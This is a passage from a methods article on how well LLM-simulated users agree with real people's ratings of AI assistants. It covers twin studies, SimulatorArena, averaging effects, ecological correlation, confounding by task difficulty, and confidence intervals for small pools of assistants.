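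Participants completed four trials, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote one opening message and saw four models' replies side by side under anonymous labels. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked them from best to worst and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o played a simulated twin of each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description of their values and their own statement of how AI should behave. These came from the 2023 study, so they couldn't contain reactions to the new conversations. 92% of the participants agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

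The researchers tested the twins in two ways. In the first, the twin read the four transcripts from the person's own trial and ranked the models. In the second, the twin received only the subject, held its own conversations with all four models for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked them. Neither test used a separate rater.

After excluding trials with technical errors, Kirk and colleagues had 1,855 matched trials from 497 people. They calculated Kendall's τ within each trial, over the six possible pairs of models, and averaged the results. For a human ceiling, they turned each person's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly.

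| Compared with the person's ranking | Mean τ | Correct favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Twin that read the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

Ignoring ties, the first twin ordered about 61% of the pairs correctly and the second about 56%. People agreed with themselves on about 79%.

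The ceiling of 0.57 is a fair standard for the first twin, which judged the same conversations as the person. The first twin still falls far below it, so much of the problem is that GPT-4o predicted this particular person's preferences poorly. The ceiling is too demanding for the second twin, because people gave both of their answers within minutes and about the same conversations. They might have changed their rankings too if they had come back another day for four new conversations. The fall from 0.22 to 0.11 therefore reflects some mixture of poor simulation and ordinary variation between conversations. A different opening message doesn't seem to be the main cause, because τ stayed at about 0.1 when the researchers gave the twin the person's real one.

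The twins can also be compared with a baseline that ignores the individual and predicts the group's order of preference in every trial. As a group, people preferred the personalised model, followed by the pooled, base and prompted ones. Given the pairwise win rates in the researchers' statistical model, predicting this order would give a mean τ of about 0.18. It would also name the right favorite about 31% of the time. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the human results, but the comparison still suggests that neither kind of twin came close to predicting personal taste. The twins that held their own conversations had a lower τ than the baseline and named the favorite about equally often, while the twins that read the transcripts had only a slightly higher τ.

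#### Position bias

The order in which the twins saw the models strongly affected their rankings. Kirk and colleagues randomised this order, so the favourite should have been in each position in about 25% of trials. The table shows how often it was in the first and last positions.

| Who ranked | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Twins that read the person's transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
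| Twins that held their own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People slightly favored the last position, while the twins favored the first despite an instruction in their prompt not to let the order influence the ranking. A twin that had held its own conversations was about six times as likely to choose the first model as the last.

This bias can badly distort a single trial, where a model may win because it came first. Over many trials with a random order, it affects all four models equally. If the researchers had always used the same order, the bias would have looked like a consistent preference for one model. Evaluators can reduce it by having the simulator rank the same conversations in several orders and averaging the results. SimulatorArena avoids it by scoring one conversation at a time.

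#### The same twins, taken together

Kirk and colleagues also combined all the rankings into a single strength score for each model, its estimated chance of coming first among the four. Based on the human rankings, this was 0.31 for the personalised model, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the base model and 0.17 for the prompted one. Human and simulated scores correlated at 0.99 for the twins that read the transcripts and 0.98 for those that held their own conversations, although four models are very few for a correlation.

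The twins with lower individual accuracy ranked the models in the same order as people did. The other twins swapped the top two, but people barely distinguished between these models, choosing the personalised one in about 51% of direct comparisons. A weak tendency to prefer the same models as people becomes clear over 1,855 trials, even though it is hard to see in a single trial.

These results come from a 2024 model with a fairly simple prompt. Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators may perform better, so 0.11 and 0.22 aren't necessarily limits for simulated users in general. The contrast between the two levels is the more lasting finding, because it appeared with the same twins in the same trials.

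### Simulators with latent feedback

One way to improve individual predictions is to train the simulator to evaluate each of the assistant's replies before it writes the next message. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to do this in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Each written evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, the type of reaction and a short summary of any praise or criticism. The assistant sees only the message that follows.

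The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's users hadn't recorded such evaluations, so the simulators learned from ones that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the conversation and the user's next message.

Naous and colleagues compared simulated ratings with real ones, using the human conversations in SimulatorArena. They had the simulator rate each of the assistant's replies, showing it the conversation up to that point. They averaged these ratings and compared the average with the person's rating of the whole conversation. The table gives Spearman's ρ for the trained simulators and for ordinary Gemma models prompted to act as the user.

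| Model size | Writing, prompted | Writing, trained | Tutoring, prompted | Tutoring, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.073 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.440 |
| 12 billion | 0.158 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.412 |
| 27 billion | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.390 |

Training helped in document writing, although the gain for the largest model wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Gemma, training made no clear difference in tutoring. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models, the two smaller ones improved in tutoring, one of them from 0.129 to 0.384.

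This experiment tests the simulator as a rater, not as a simulated user. The person had already written every user message and the assistant had already replied, so the test couldn't detect whether the simulator would have revealed the solution too early or accepted a poor draft. It is the same kind of test as the comparison that Dou and colleagues used to choose their rater.

For the same reason, the results help to explain SimulatorArena's low correlations. In tutoring, the trained Gemma models reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.44 when given the conversations that people had rated, while the best fully simulated conversations reached 0.383. If replacing the real conversation with a simulated one were the main problem, the gap should be larger. The comparison is only approximate, because the two studies used different raters and Naous and colleagues included the 23 single-turn tutoring conversations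 that Dou and colleagues had removed. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement arises because a person's rating is hard to predict, even with the full transcript.

### When single conversations matter

Personalisation depends on agreement at this level, because a developer who wants to know which of four models suits a particular user can't rely on the average preference of 500 people. The PRISM-X twins reproduced that average well but predicted individual preferences poorly, so their aggregate correlation of 0.98 is not evidence that they could choose a model for each user.

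Agreement on single conversations also matters for identifying users who had a bad experience. Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 users and flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If the scores correlate at 0.38 with the users' real ratings and both follow a bell curve, about 26 of those 100 will be among the 100 least satisfied users. Random selection would find 10. The flags could help a team decide whom to interview first, but they would miss about three-quarters of the least satisfied users.

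A developer who only wants examples of an assistant's mistakes doesn't need the simulated conversation to match anything that happened to a real user, because the developer can read it and check whether the mistake is genuine. The rater still has to recognise mistakes in the transcript, and the test by Naous and colleagues is closer to this use than a comparison between separate conversations is.

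A simulator can rank assistants correctly without predicting individual ratings accurately. If its scores for single conversations are typically off by 2 points in random directions, the average over 100 independent conversations is off by only about 0.2. But if it consistently gives long-winded assistants half a point too much, averaging more conversations won't remove the error. Either kind of error can cause a low correlation across single conversations, so a low correlation doesn't show whether a simulator will rank assistants correctly.

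## Averaging by assistant and task difficulty

Random errors in single ratings largely cancel out in an average, so Dou and colleagues compare the average human rating with the average simulated score in each of 27 cells. Each cell pairs one of nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types.

Every writing cell holds 17 conversations. Tutoring cells hold about 16 on average, but those at level 3 hold at most 8 and those at level 4 hold up to 26. The correlation gives a cell of 8 the same weight as a cell of 26, although the smaller cell's average is much less certain.

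Dou and colleagues focus on averages by assistant and difficulty because these are less noisy than ratings of single conversations and more detailed than one average per assistant. For example, a tutor may explain level 3 problems well but level 5 problems poorly, which a single average would hide. The table gives Spearman's ρ across the 27 cells for seven of their simulators.

| Simulator | Tutoring | Document writing |
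|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.550 | 0.263 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 0.607 | 0.545 |
| Length control | 0.657 | 0.707 |
| Profile: knowledge or preferences | 0.700 | 0.613 |
| Profile: interaction style | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Full profile | 0.647 | 0.704 |
| Full profile with length control | 0.744 | 0.637 |

The study's main claim rests on comparing the reasoning baseline with the interaction-style profile in tutoring and with the full profile in document writing.

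The interaction-style simulator reached only 0.358 across single tutoring conversations. The 0.774 figure comes from the same ratings of the same conversations, so the simulator can't have caused the difference.

### Why averages agree better than single ratings

A rating can be written as $x = c + e$. The cell effect $c$ is the rating one would expect for this assistant at this difficulty. The noise $e$ is everything else, including the person's taste and mood, the particular problem and the course the conversation happened to take. Let λ be the share of the variance that lies between cells:

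$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

All the conversations in a cell have the same $c$, so averaging $n$ of them leaves it unchanged. If the noise in one conversation is independent of the noise in the others, averaging divides its variance by $n$. The reliability of the average is then

$$R_n = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(e)/n} = \frac{n\lambda}{1+(n-1)\lambda}.$$

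Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to work out how much longer a test must be to give reliable scores. Combined with the attenuation formula, it predicts the correlation between human and simulated averages. If λ is the same for both and their noise is unrelated, the expected correlation is $R_n$ times the correlation between the true cell effects.

The next table assumes that λ is 0.25. One column is for a simulator whose cell effects match the human ones perfectly, and the other is for a simulator whose cell effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ones.

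| Conversations per average | Perfect match | True correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The perfect simulator's correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.94 as more conversations go into each average, though the simulator itself doesn't change. The mediocre simulator has a higher correlation on averages of 16 conversations than the perfect one has on single conversations. A correlation between averages therefore means little unless the reader knows how many conversations went into each average.

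*Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* (Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks, 2017) demonstrates the effect of averaging with generated data, presented as guesses about room temperature. Ten people guess the temperature in each of 100 rooms, and ten different people guess the next day, when the rooms are unchanged. Only about 15% of the variance in the guesses comes from real differences between rooms. Single guesses from the two days correlate at 0.147. Average guesses correlate at 0.24 with two people per room, 0.61 with ten and 0.94 with 100.

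The order of the guesses within a room makes no practical difference to these results, because each pair is two strangers who share only the room. Similarly, shuffling the human ratings within every SimulatorArena cell would match each simulated student with the wrong real one but leave the correlation across the 27 cell averages unchanged. The correlation can therefore show whether the profiles improve the averages, but not whether a profile captures the individual it describes.

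Averaging doesn't create agreement where the underlying judgements differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of language-model judges scored the same 300 responses for traits such as guardedness and deference. For single responses, the correlation between the people's scores and the judges' ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but the judges still approximated people poorly on deference.

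Averaging alone could explain the rise from 0.358 to 0.774 in SimulatorArena. With λ at 0.43 on both sides and a correlation of 0.84 between the true cell effects, the formula gives 0.36 for single conversations and 0.78 for averages of 16. Other combinations of values fit equally well, and the formula is only approximate for Spearman's ρ, so these values are illustrative rather than estimates of the simulator's true accuracy.

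### Robinson's warning about group averages

The general problem is much older than language models. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson criticized researchers who used correlations across areas to draw conclusions about people. He called these correlations "ecological", meaning that each data point describes a group.

Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which recorded whether people aged ten and over could read and write. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regions.

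A correlation across groups can even have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, with an individual correlation of 0.118. But states with a higher percentage of immigrants had less illiteracy, and the correlation across states was −0.526. Immigrants tended to live in states where most people could read, so the state correlation mainly reflected where they had settled.

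Robinson also gave the formula that connects the levels. Rearranged to put the individual correlation on the left, it is

$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among individuals in the same group. $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variation in $x$ that lies between groups, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for $y$. These shares are a little larger than λ because they include chance differences between the group averages.

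This formula applies to the invented ratings of assistants P, Q and R, where the correlation was 0.41 for single conversations and 0.87 for cells. Differences between cells make up 39% of the variation in the human ratings and 56% of the variation in the simulated scores, so $\eta_x\eta_y = \sqrt{0.39 \times 0.56} \approx 0.47$. The correlation within cells is zero, so the correlation for single conversations is 0.47 × 0.87 ≈ 0.41.

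The formula also explains why larger groups usually give higher correlations, as when Robinson moved from states to regions. Merging groups makes each one more mixed, so the correlation within groups rises and the share of variation between groups falls. The first change tends to lower the correlation between groups and the second tends to raise it, but Robinson found that the second effect is usually stronger. If Dou and colleagues had merged levels 4 and 5, leaving 18 larger cells, the same simulator would probably have produced a higher correlation.

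Robinson concluded that group correlations can't replace individual ones. By the same reasoning, SimulatorArena's 0.774 doesn't measure how accurately the simulator predicts one student's opinion.

Bliese and colleagues add that an average may measure something different from the individual answers. In data from 7,382 soldiers in 99 army companies, longer working hours went with lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.16 across soldiers and −0.71 across company averages. They suggest that a company's average reflects the hours the army demands, since few whole companies would work 14 hours a day by choice. Similarly, the average rating in a cell provides information about the assistant and the task that a single rating cannot.

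The correlation describes combinations of an assistant and a task difficulty, but an evaluator has to choose between assistants.

### How difficulty can produce the agreement

A cell average depends on the assistant and the difficulty of the tasks. If both people and simulated users give lower ratings after hard problems, their cell averages will rise and fall together, even if they disagree completely about the assistants.

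Suppose the average rating is 6. Easy problems add 2 points and hard ones subtract 2, for both people and the simulator. People rate assistant A half a point above average and assistant C half a point below, while the simulator does the reverse. Each pair below shows the human average on the left and the simulated average on the right.

| Assistant | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5/7.5 | 6.5/5.5 | 4.5/3.5 |
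| B | 8.0/8.0 | 6.0/6.0 | 4.0/4.0 |
| C | 7.5/8.5 | 5.5/6.5 | 3.5/4.5 |

Over the nine cells, the squared difficulty effects add up to 24 and the squared assistant effects to 1.5. The difficulty effects agree, so they add 24 to the numerator of Pearson's r. The assistant effects are opposite, so they subtract 1.5. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{24-1.5}{24+1.5} \approx 0.88.$$

But the simulator reverses people's ranking of the assistants at every difficulty, so an evaluator who trusted it would choose C, the assistant people like least. A rater that ignored the assistant and gave 8 for easy problems, 6 for medium ones and 4 for hard ones would have an even higher correlation, 0.97.

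Machine translation researchers have deliberately built such a rater. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation, they compare automatic scores for translations with human scores. The translation systems correspond to assistants, and the source sentences to tasks. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the human score from the source sentence alone. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its scores can't distinguish good systems from bad ones.

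When Perrella and colleagues compared all Chinese-to-English translations at once, the source-only model tied for fourth place among the automatic metrics, ahead of several established ones. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, it fell to the bottom, while a metric based on GPT-4 rose from seventh place to a tie for first. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) found the same problem in English-to-German data from the following year. The source-only model had a correlation of 0.262 over all translations, which put it 13th of 26 metrics, but a correlation of exactly 0 among translations of the same sentence.

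A similar control would be easy to add to a study of simulated users. The rater could predict a score from the problem and the user's profile, without any conversation. If these predictions correlated with the human cell averages almost as well as the simulated scores did, the simulated conversations would add very little to the agreement with human ratings. In SimulatorArena, such a control could also reveal information about the original assistant that had leaked into the profiles.

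*ChatBench* (2025) compares how often real and simulated users reach the correct answer to the same question with the same AI system. With its trained simulator, the two rates correlated across questions at 0.63 for one AI system and 0.65 for another. Each correlation covers only one system, so it measures how well the simulator predicts which questions lead to mistakes. A developer could use these predictions to find weak areas, but the correlations don't show which of the two systems is better.

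#### How much this could matter in SimulatorArena

The 27 cells in SimulatorArena form 351 pairs. Only 108 of them compare two assistants at the same difficulty. Another 27 compare an assistant with itself at two difficulties, and the remaining 216 differ in both assistant and difficulty.

If difficulty affected the ratings more than the choice of assistant did, a simulator could do well on these pairs without any information about the assistants. If it ordered the difficulty levels correctly and the assistants at random, it would order 297 of the 351 pairs correctly on average, for a Kendall's τ of 0.69. The interaction-style simulator had a τ of 0.586 in tutoring.

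Difficulty probably doesn't dominate to that extent in tutoring. The assistants' average human ratings there range from 5.61 to 8.41, so the choice of assistant matters. The simulated and human rankings also agree closely when each assistant's three cells are merged into one average. Difficulty can't easily explain that agreement, because every assistant had nearly the same mix of difficulty levels.

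The results for document writing are less clear, because most of the assistants had similar ratings and Spearman's ρ drops sharply when the cells are merged. Some of the agreement across cells may come from the type of document. For example, if people and the simulator both rated emails higher than stories, the correlation would rise even if they disagreed about the assistants.

### Comparing assistants at the same difficulty

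Three methods can separate agreement about assistants from agreement about difficulty.

The simplest is to **center the scores within each difficulty**. The evaluator subtracts each level's average from every cell at that level, separately for the human and simulated scores. Each centered score shows how far an assistant is above or below the average at that level. In the example with assistants A, B and C, centering removes the 2-point difficulty effects and changes the correlation from 0.88 to −1. With P, Q and R, whose order the simulator gets right, the correlation falls only from 0.87 to 0.79.

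A second method is to **calculate a separate correlation at each difficulty level**. For P, Q and R, the correlation is 0.5 on easy tasks, where the simulator rates Q above P, and 1 on hard tasks. Separate correlations can reveal that a simulator plays a beginner convincingly but fails with advanced problems. In SimulatorArena, however, each correlation would be calculated from nine assistants, and each assistant's level 3 average would come from at most eight conversations, so the three correlations would vary a good deal by chance.

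Dilanni and Deutsch combine the advantages of both approaches by taking the difference in score between each pair of translations of the same sentence, then calculating one Pearson correlation over all these differences. This excludes comparisons between different sentences without requiring hundreds of correlations calculated from a few points each. When they added random errors that affected all translations of a sentence equally, the ordinary correlation over all translations fell, but their correlation didn't change.

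SimulatorArena's human data don't allow such exact comparisons, because the assistants rarely faced the same problem. If one assistant got easier problems within level 4, centering would not remove that advantage.

The third method is a **mixed model**, a regression that estimates several sources of variation together. For conversation $k$ with assistant $i$ at difficulty $j$, the score is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + d_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

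The overall average is $\mu$, the assistant's effect is $a_i$ and the effect of difficulty is $d_j$. The interaction $g_{ij}$ allows an assistant to be unusually good or bad at one difficulty level, and $e_{ijk}$ is the noise in a single conversation. The evaluator fits this equation to the human and simulated scores together, with separate effects for each set, and estimates the correlation between the two sets of $a_i$. That correlation measures agreement about assistants, separately from the effect of difficulty.

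A mixed model works with single conversations, so it can account for an average over 8 conversations being less certain than an average over 26. It can also include an effect for each participant, which would adjust for how strict or lenient they are in the same step. With only three difficulty levels, it is best to estimate a fixed value for each $d_j$. The assistants' effects can be treated as a sample from a wider range of assistants, although nine is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

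*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind for benchmarks that a language model scores. The model has separate effects for the system, the test item and the judge, and for every combination of them. The effect for the combination of judge and system captures a judge's consistent preference for one system, which adding items can't average out. The study also ran every test three times, because a single run can't separate random noise from a judge's unusual reaction to one system on one item.

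All three methods shift the question from absolute ratings to relative ones. As Bliese and colleagues explain, a centered score gives a position relative to the group, not an absolute value. An assistant can be the best of nine on level 5 problems and still be too poor to use. Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing translations of the same sentence, but accept that only a comparison across all sentences tests whether a metric recognizes good and bad translations in absolute terms.

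A lower correlation after centering therefore doesn't always mean the simulator is bad. Centering removes the large differences between easy and hard tasks, and the smaller differences between assistants are harder to detect against the same noise. But only those smaller differences matter when choosing between assistants.

### Why 27 cells are not 27 independent results

Dividing nine assistants into 27 cells triples the number of points in the correlation without adding any assistants. Each assistant's three cells share its peculiarities, so the same error can appear three times. For example, if a simulated student likes long explanations more than real students do, it will rate a long-winded tutor too high at level 3, and most likely at levels 4 and 5 as well.

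All nine cells at a given level also have the same task difficulty. The tutoring ratings came from the same 66 people, most of whom contributed to several cells.

Treating the cells as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. For a correlation of 0.774, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.89 with 27 independent points, but about 0.23 to 0.95 with nine. The right interval depends on how similar an assistant's three errors are. If they were identical, the cells would carry little more information than nine points. The correlation would rest on only three difficulty levels if it came mostly from difficulty.

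Bliese and colleagues measured this kind of error in their generated temperature data. An ordinary regression treated all 1,000 guesses as independent and gave a standard error of 0.073 for the effect of the room averages. A mixed model, which accounted for the rooms, gave 0.089, so the ordinary regression understated the uncertainty by nearly a fifth.

Resampling can give a more realistic interval if it keeps related results together. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a method for simulating users, tests six simulation methods with four language models, for 24 cells in total. To test how stable the rankings are, the researchers resampled whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculated the ranking each time. All the results for a task stayed together, so a task that favored one method counted as one piece of evidence. With a second judge model, the researchers' own method came first in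 95.5% to 99.9% of the resamples, depending on the language model.

Resampling tasks shows whether a result would hold with other tasks. To find out whether SimulatorArena's correlation would hold with other assistants, an evaluator would have to resample whole assistants, keeping each one's three cells together. With only nine assistants, the interval would still be rough, but it would reflect the number of assistants that people rated.

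### Choosing the groups in advance

Researchers can group the same conversations by two levels of difficulty or five, by the subject of the problem, by the participant's ability or by the conversation's length. Each grouping gives a different correlation, and someone who tried them all could report the highest. Similarly, in geography, redrawing the boundaries between districts can change a correlation even if nobody moves.

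The simulator that ranks first also depends on the correlation measure and the level of averaging. In SimulatorArena's tutoring data, the interaction-style profile has the highest Spearman correlation across cells, but the full profile with length control has the highest Pearson's r across the same cells, at 0.783 compared with 0.720 for the interaction-style profile. The full profile with length control also leads across single conversations, while the reasoning baseline, which uses no profile, leads when each assistant has one average.

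*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) examined this problem for automatic scores of generated text. It combined four ways of grouping the scores with three correlation coefficients to get 12 measures of agreement with people. No two measures ranked the automatic scores identically, and changing the grouping caused more disagreement than changing the coefficient alone.

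The yearly comparison of machine translation metrics has changed how it groups translations. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), it traditionally grouped them by source sentence, then used no grouping in 2021 and three different groupings in 2022. Perrella and colleagues report that it returned to no grouping in 2023, when their source-only model would have tied for fourth place in Chinese-to-English. The organizers dropped the groups because they considered any grouping a partial view, but a metric's rank in different years partly depends on the rules of the comparison.

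Dou and colleagues chose their cells for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. They also report the correlations at the other levels, so readers can see how much the choice matters. A later study can go further by writing down the grouping, the correlation coefficient, the minimum cell size and the rules for excluding conversations before calculating any correlations.

The choice of groups should depend on the decision the test is meant to support. A school that wants one tutor for all its students needs agreement on averages over the mix of problems those students will bring. A school that wants a tutor for its competition team needs agreement at level 5, and a high correlation across all 27 cells could hide poor agreement there.

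## One score per assistant: what a small pool can and cannot show

An evaluator who has to choose an assistant usually wants a single score for each one. Averaging all of an assistant's tutoring conversations in SimulatorArena turns the 27 cells into nine points. At this level, all eleven simulators that Dou and colleagues tested agree closely with people:

| Simulator | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Pearson's r |
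|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.900 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.860 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.896 |
| Length control | 0.850 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.862 |
| Profile: knowledge | 0.900 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.918 |
| Profile: writing style | 0.917 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.850 |
| Profile: interaction style | 0.883 | 0.722 | 5 | 0.948 |
| Full profile | 0.933 | 0.833 | 3 | 0.883 |
| Knowledge with length control | 0.950 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.925 |
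| Writing style with length control | 0.900 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.840 |
| Interaction style with length control | 0.900 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.942 |
| Full profile with length control | 0.917 | 0.778 | 4 | 0.941 |

The interaction-style profile, which did best across the 27 cells, ranks tenth of eleven on Spearman's ρ but first on Pearson's r. The reasoning baseline ranks first on ρ and sixth on r. The differences in scores are too small to show whether profiles help, even though the two rankings suggest opposite answers.

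With nine assistants, rank correlations change in large steps. If two assistants that are neighbors in both rankings swap places in one of them, the sum of squared rank differences rises by 2 and Spearman's ρ falls by 12/720, or 0.017. Kendall's τ falls by 2/36, or 0.056. The difference between the zero-shot simulator's ρ of 0.900 and the interaction-style profile's 0.883 is therefore equivalent to one swap. Two such swaps in different parts of perfectly matching rankings would give the reasoning baseline's 0.967.

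The human ranking is too uncertain to put so much weight on one or two swaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had average tutoring ratings of 8.20 and 8.18, and the two Phi-3 models had 5.67 and 5.61. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 50 ratings has a standard error of about 0.28, so a second group of participants could easily reverse the order within both pairs.

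### Confidence intervals for a handful of assistants

The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation is the Fisher transformation. It stretches the scale near 1, where correlations are squeezed together, adds and subtracts a margin of error, and converts the result back:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of assistants, and $c$ is 1 for Pearson's r and larger for rank correlations. A common choice for ranks, $c^2 = 1.06$, gives a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.98 for a ρ of 0.90 over nine assistants. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) uses $c^2 = 1+\rho^2/2$, which gives 0.48 to 0.98. The next table uses this second formula to show the interval for the same correlation in pools of different sizes.

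| Assistants in the pool | Approximate 95% interval for ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

All eleven tutoring correlations lie inside the interval for nine assistants.

The difference between 0.57 and 0.48 shows that the formula is rough for small pools. It assumes normally distributed scores, and it can't handle a perfect ranking, because arctanh(1) is infinite. It also treats the assistants as independent draws from a larger population, but three of the nine in SimulatorArena come from OpenAI, two from Meta and two from Microsoft. If a simulator misjudges something that one company's models have in common, the same mistake counts two or three times, so the interval may be too narrow.

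### Counting every possible order

An exact permutation test avoids these assumptions by measuring only how often a random ranking would agree with people this well. The evaluator keeps the human order fixed, lists every possible simulated order, and counts those that agree at least as well as the observed one.

Nine assistants have 362,880 possible orders. Of these, 2,298 get six pairs or fewer wrong, so a random ranking would do at least as well as the weakest simulator in the table, length control, about 0.6% of the time. Only 44 orders, about 0.01%, get two pairs or fewer wrong. All eleven simulators are clearly better than random, but this test doesn't show by how much, or which one is best.

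In smaller pools, even perfect agreement is weak evidence. Four assistants have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human one about 4% of the time. PRISM-X's correlation of 0.98 comes from a pool of this size. In a two-sided test, a complete reversal counts as equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value with four assistants is 2/24, or 8%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. With five assistants, the minimum is 2/120, or 1.7%.

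A different permutation test compares two simulators. Their correlations depend on the same human ratings, so overlapping intervals don't prove that the simulators are equally good. The evaluator puts both sets of scores on the same scale, then swaps scores between the simulators at random and recalculates the difference in correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference arises by chance if the simulators are interchangeable.

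Deutsch and colleagues checked how well such tests detect a real difference. They weakened ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, by computing it on only a random part of each summary. Their permutation test detected the difference between the original and weakened versions more often than the alternatives did. Williams' test, which Dou and colleagues used to compare the reasoning baseline with their best profiles, almost never detected it. Williams' test did better on machine translation data, where correlations averaged 0.9, finding significant differences in 81 of 231 comparisons. When the researchers shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only 3.

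### More conversations or more assistants

A measured correlation is uncertain because it depends on which conversations went into each assistant's average and on which assistants were included. Collecting 500 conversations per assistant instead of 50 would make the nine averages much more precise, but it would not reduce the uncertainty from having only nine assistants.

The uncertainty over assistants matters to anyone who wants to use the simulator on a new model, such as GPT-5, but an evaluator who cares only about these nine assistants can ignore it.

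Resampling, or bootstrapping, can estimate both kinds of uncertainty. For SimulatorArena, it would work as follows:

1. Draw nine assistants at random from the nine, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each assistant drawn, draw as many of its conversations as it originally had, also with replacement, keeping each human rating with its simulated score.
3. Calculate the averages and their correlation.
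4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations.

Skipping step 1 gives the uncertainty from conversations alone, and skipping step 2 gives the uncertainty from assistants alone. A more careful version would draw whole participants, because ratings from the same person are not independent.

Deutsch and colleagues introduced this three-way comparison in research on automatic summaries, where the items to rank are summarization systems and the inputs are documents. They split the systems and documents in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times on each of three datasets. The table gives the results for QAEval, an automatic score, using system-level Pearson's r.

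| Method | Share of intervals containing the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling documents only | 58% to 70% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% to 81% |
| Resampling both | 82% to 98% |
| Fisher transformation | 72% to 87% |

They conclude that resampling both systems and documents works best, because its coverage comes closest to 95%. That target is too high, because the correlation in the other half is also an estimate. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation contains a second, equally uncertain estimate only about 83% of the time. By this standard, resampling both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three datasets. Resampling documents alone gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard, so leaving out the choice of systems makes the result look too certain.

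The intervals from resampling both could be very wide. For one version of ROUGE, the interval for Kendall's τ over 16 systems was −0.09 to 0.84, which means the metric might order more than nine pairs in ten correctly, or fewer than half.

Resampling also has problems when the pool is small. Nine random draws with replacement from a pool of nine assistants include only about six different ones on average, and the duplicates tie with each other. Resampling also can't represent a kind of assistant that isn't in the pool.

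Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, used the method to test an improvement that needs no new human judgments. People had judged 100 summaries per system, and earlier studies calculated the automatic scores from the same 100. The researchers instead calculated the automatic scores from all 11,490 documents. This removed about 99% of the variance in the automatic averages and made the intervals for the correlations 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other. The human judgments then became the main limit on precision. When the researchers ranked the systems from two random sets of 100 human-judged documents, the two rankings agreed at a τ of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

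Evaluators of simulated users can do the same, because simulated conversations are cheap. In SimulatorArena, however, the human averages would still depend on which problems participants chose.

### AutoSim: a ranking of twelve search systems

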